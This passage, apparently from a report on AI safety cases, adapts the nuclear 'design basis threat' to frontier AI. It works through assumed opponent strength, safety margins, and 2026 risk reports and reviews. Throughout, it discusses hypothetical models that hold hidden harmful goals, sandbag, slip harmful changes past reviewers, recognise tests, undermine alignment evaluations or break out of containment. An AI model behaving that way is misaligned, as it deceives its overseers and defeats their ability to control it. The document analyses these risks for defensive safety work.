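A developer can assume an opponent that is more capable than an average system but not flawless, specify its powers, and require the safeguards to hold against anything it might do with them. Nuclear regulators have done this for decades, and they call the specified opponent the *design basis threat*.

Governments decide what threat a nuclear plant must defend against, because the plant's owner has a financial reason to assume a weak attacker. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides this for commercial power plants. The version it adopted in 2007 described well-trained attackers willing to kill and die. They could carry automatic weapons and explosives, attack in several groups through different entrances, use vehicle bombs on land or water, and have help from someone inside the plant. The rule also covered cyberattacks.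 The NRC kept details such as the number of attackers secret and tested each plant with mock attacks at least once every three years.

The NRC has mostly revised its assumed threat after attacks. In 1993, an intruder drove a car into the Three Mile Island plant, and terrorists bombed the World Trade Center from a van. The NRC added vehicle bombs to the assumed threat the following year. It strengthened the assumed threat again in 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

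The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2006 that the NRC's staff had changed their draft of that revision after the nuclear industry objected to including certain weapons. The staff attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence, but the auditors thought the process made it look as if the assumed threat depended on what the industry considered feasible to defend against.

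A nuclear plant's owner does not have to stop an attack beyond the stated threat, such as one by a foreign army. Others are responsible for that, but the owner must still limit the damage. The NRC also left active defence against aircraft to the military and other federal bodies. It separately required owners to prepare to keep nuclear fuel cool after fire or explosions had destroyed a large area of the plant.

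The same approach gives a simple bound for AI. Suppose the safeguards keep the chance of harm at or below ε against any opponent within the stated threat, and d is the chance that the real opponent is stronger. Then

P(harm) ≤ ε + d

With ε at 0.1% and d at 2%, the bound is 2.1%. Halving ε reduces it only to 2.05%, while halving d reduces it to 1.1%. A developer with good safeguards should then focus on finding out whether the opponent it has described is strong enough.

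The RobotCorp plan already works this way, since it specifies the opponent's skill and knowledge. A fuller description would also specify how many attempts the opponent gets, how many copies of it are running, and which people or other AI systems might help it. The developer can still assume that the opponent picks the best strategy within those limits, so this method keeps the most useful part of the flawless-system assumption.

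AI differs from nuclear security because developers make the opponent themselves. An AI developer may face a stronger opponent with every new model, whereas upgrading a reactor doesn't make a power plant's attackers stronger. The developer can also decide not to build a model that exceeds the stated threat. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, describes a proposal of this kind by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who want shared standards to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as people gain confidence in safety techniques, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models crossed one.

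OpenAI suggests basing the limits on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories would struggle to compare their figures, and that perplexity misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore stay at 8 while becoming much better at planning an attack. Outsiders can't check the figures that OpenAI has published, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

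### Measured ability with a safety margin

A less demanding option is to measure what a system can do and then assume it can do somewhat more. Engineers similarly build a bridge to carry 20 tonnes when they expect a load of 10.

Suppose tests find that an agent gets a harmful change past its reviewers in 2% of attempts, and the developer can tolerate a rate of up to 15%. The true rate could be 7.5 times the measured rate before the safety argument failed. If the rate doubles every four months, that margin lasts nearly a year. But if better prompting would have raised the agent's measured rate to 6%, the margin is only a factor of 2.5 and lasts just over five months.

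A margin therefore has to cover both errors in the tests and growth in the model's abilities before the next tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, argued that no team of testers can find everything that users will discover after release, so developers should allow for this when setting thresholds. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cited research in which models' ability to learn from examples in their instructions emerged over a fivefold increase in computing power, and warned that the risks might change within a threefold increase or less. A company that tested only after every fourfold increase could miss such a change.

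OpenAI's thresholds also show which abilities a margin can cover. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Reaching High requires safeguards before deployment, and reaching Critical also requires them during development. OpenAI put two other abilities, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, in a research category because they did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. It therefore had no thresholds for these two, although they could make its test results unreliable.

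Safety margins become guesswork when tests are too easy to measure a model's full capability. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased system, Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If a model gets full marks, its score gives only a lower bound on its capability. Nobody can then calculate how far the model is from a danger level, so the case for assuming flawless skill becomes much stronger.

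### What developers assumed in 2026

The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 bases several of its main conclusions on measured limits in the model, and these conclusions would not hold if the model were flawless. Anthropic judged that the model could not help people create novel biological or chemical weapons well enough to reach its CB-2 threshold, because it still had weaknesses that kept it from replacing scarce experts. Anthropic also found that the model was far from able to replace the company's researchers, and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development.

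Some of the margins look thin. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's decision that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2, but complains that nobody knows what score would have changed the decision. He rejects Anthropic's conclusion about automated AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. That estimate concerned a different internal model, though Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in ability. If the threshold is a factor of 2, the estimate of 1.9 is just below it and the possible 3 is above it.

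For the risk that a model acts against people's intentions, the card refers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. That argument combines eight claims, which rest on different kinds of support:

| Claim | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Measured limits |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Motives |
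| 3. Unknown severe misalignment that is present everywhere is very unlikely | Motives |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | Motives |
| 5 and 6. Safeguards are likely, or somewhat likely, to mitigate the harm | External safeguards |
| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | Completeness of the analysis |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that somebody engineered deliberately is low | Separate arguments about people and AI systems that might cause it |

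An example with invented numbers shows how much claims about a model's motives and claims about its skill can each reduce the estimated risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden harmful goal, a 10% chance that such a model has the covert capabilities to act on it, meaning the abilities needed to undermine its overseers on purpose, and a 30% chance that the safeguards then fail. The risk is 0.03%. Now assume that the model is flawless and that the safeguards fail 60% of the time against it. If the estimate about its goal still stands, the risk is 0.6%. Under the hostile reading, which assumes that the model does have a harmful goal, the risk is 60%. In this example, the claims about motives reduce the risk by a factor of 100, and the assumed limits on skill reduce it by a factor of 20.

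But evidence about a model's motives can also depend on the limits of its abilities. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 claims that the model was unable to undermine the tests of its own alignment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. If Opus 4.6 had been flawless, it could have passed those tests whatever its goals were. Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview examined that model's capacity for hidden reasoning, secret-keeping, and careful, decisive action, all of which would help a model deceive its testers.

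Anthropic acknowledges these weak points in the August report's list of limitations. It says that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that relevant abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but that review would be worth little if Claude were hostile.

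Outside reviewers have mostly accepted Anthropic's conclusions about misalignment while doubting some of the reasons. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but considered several supporting claims weak. METR's confidence rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident, which is good evidence about a clumsy or impatient system but much weaker evidence about one that can wait. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

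METR also reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summed up the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. The forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls the support for Claims 7 and 8 unsatisfying. The objection to Claim 7 matters most for a flawless system, because it would use a route to harm that the analysts had left out.

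In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company treats full safety cases as a goal, and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new and complex behaviour as they become more capable. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. They begin with models' motives: developers should avoid rewarding cheating, so that misaligned behaviour is less likely to develop.

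By November, OpenAI said openly that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. During training it depends more on containment and monitoring, and alignment becomes more important as a model gets wider access. OpenAI therefore allows for the possibility that a model in training has bad motives, but not that it has unlimited skill. It tests its containment by having its strongest models try to break out. This test is explicit and demanding, but it is only as strong as the models OpenAI already has. If the next model is much better, the company will need a new test or a safety margin large enough to cover the difference.
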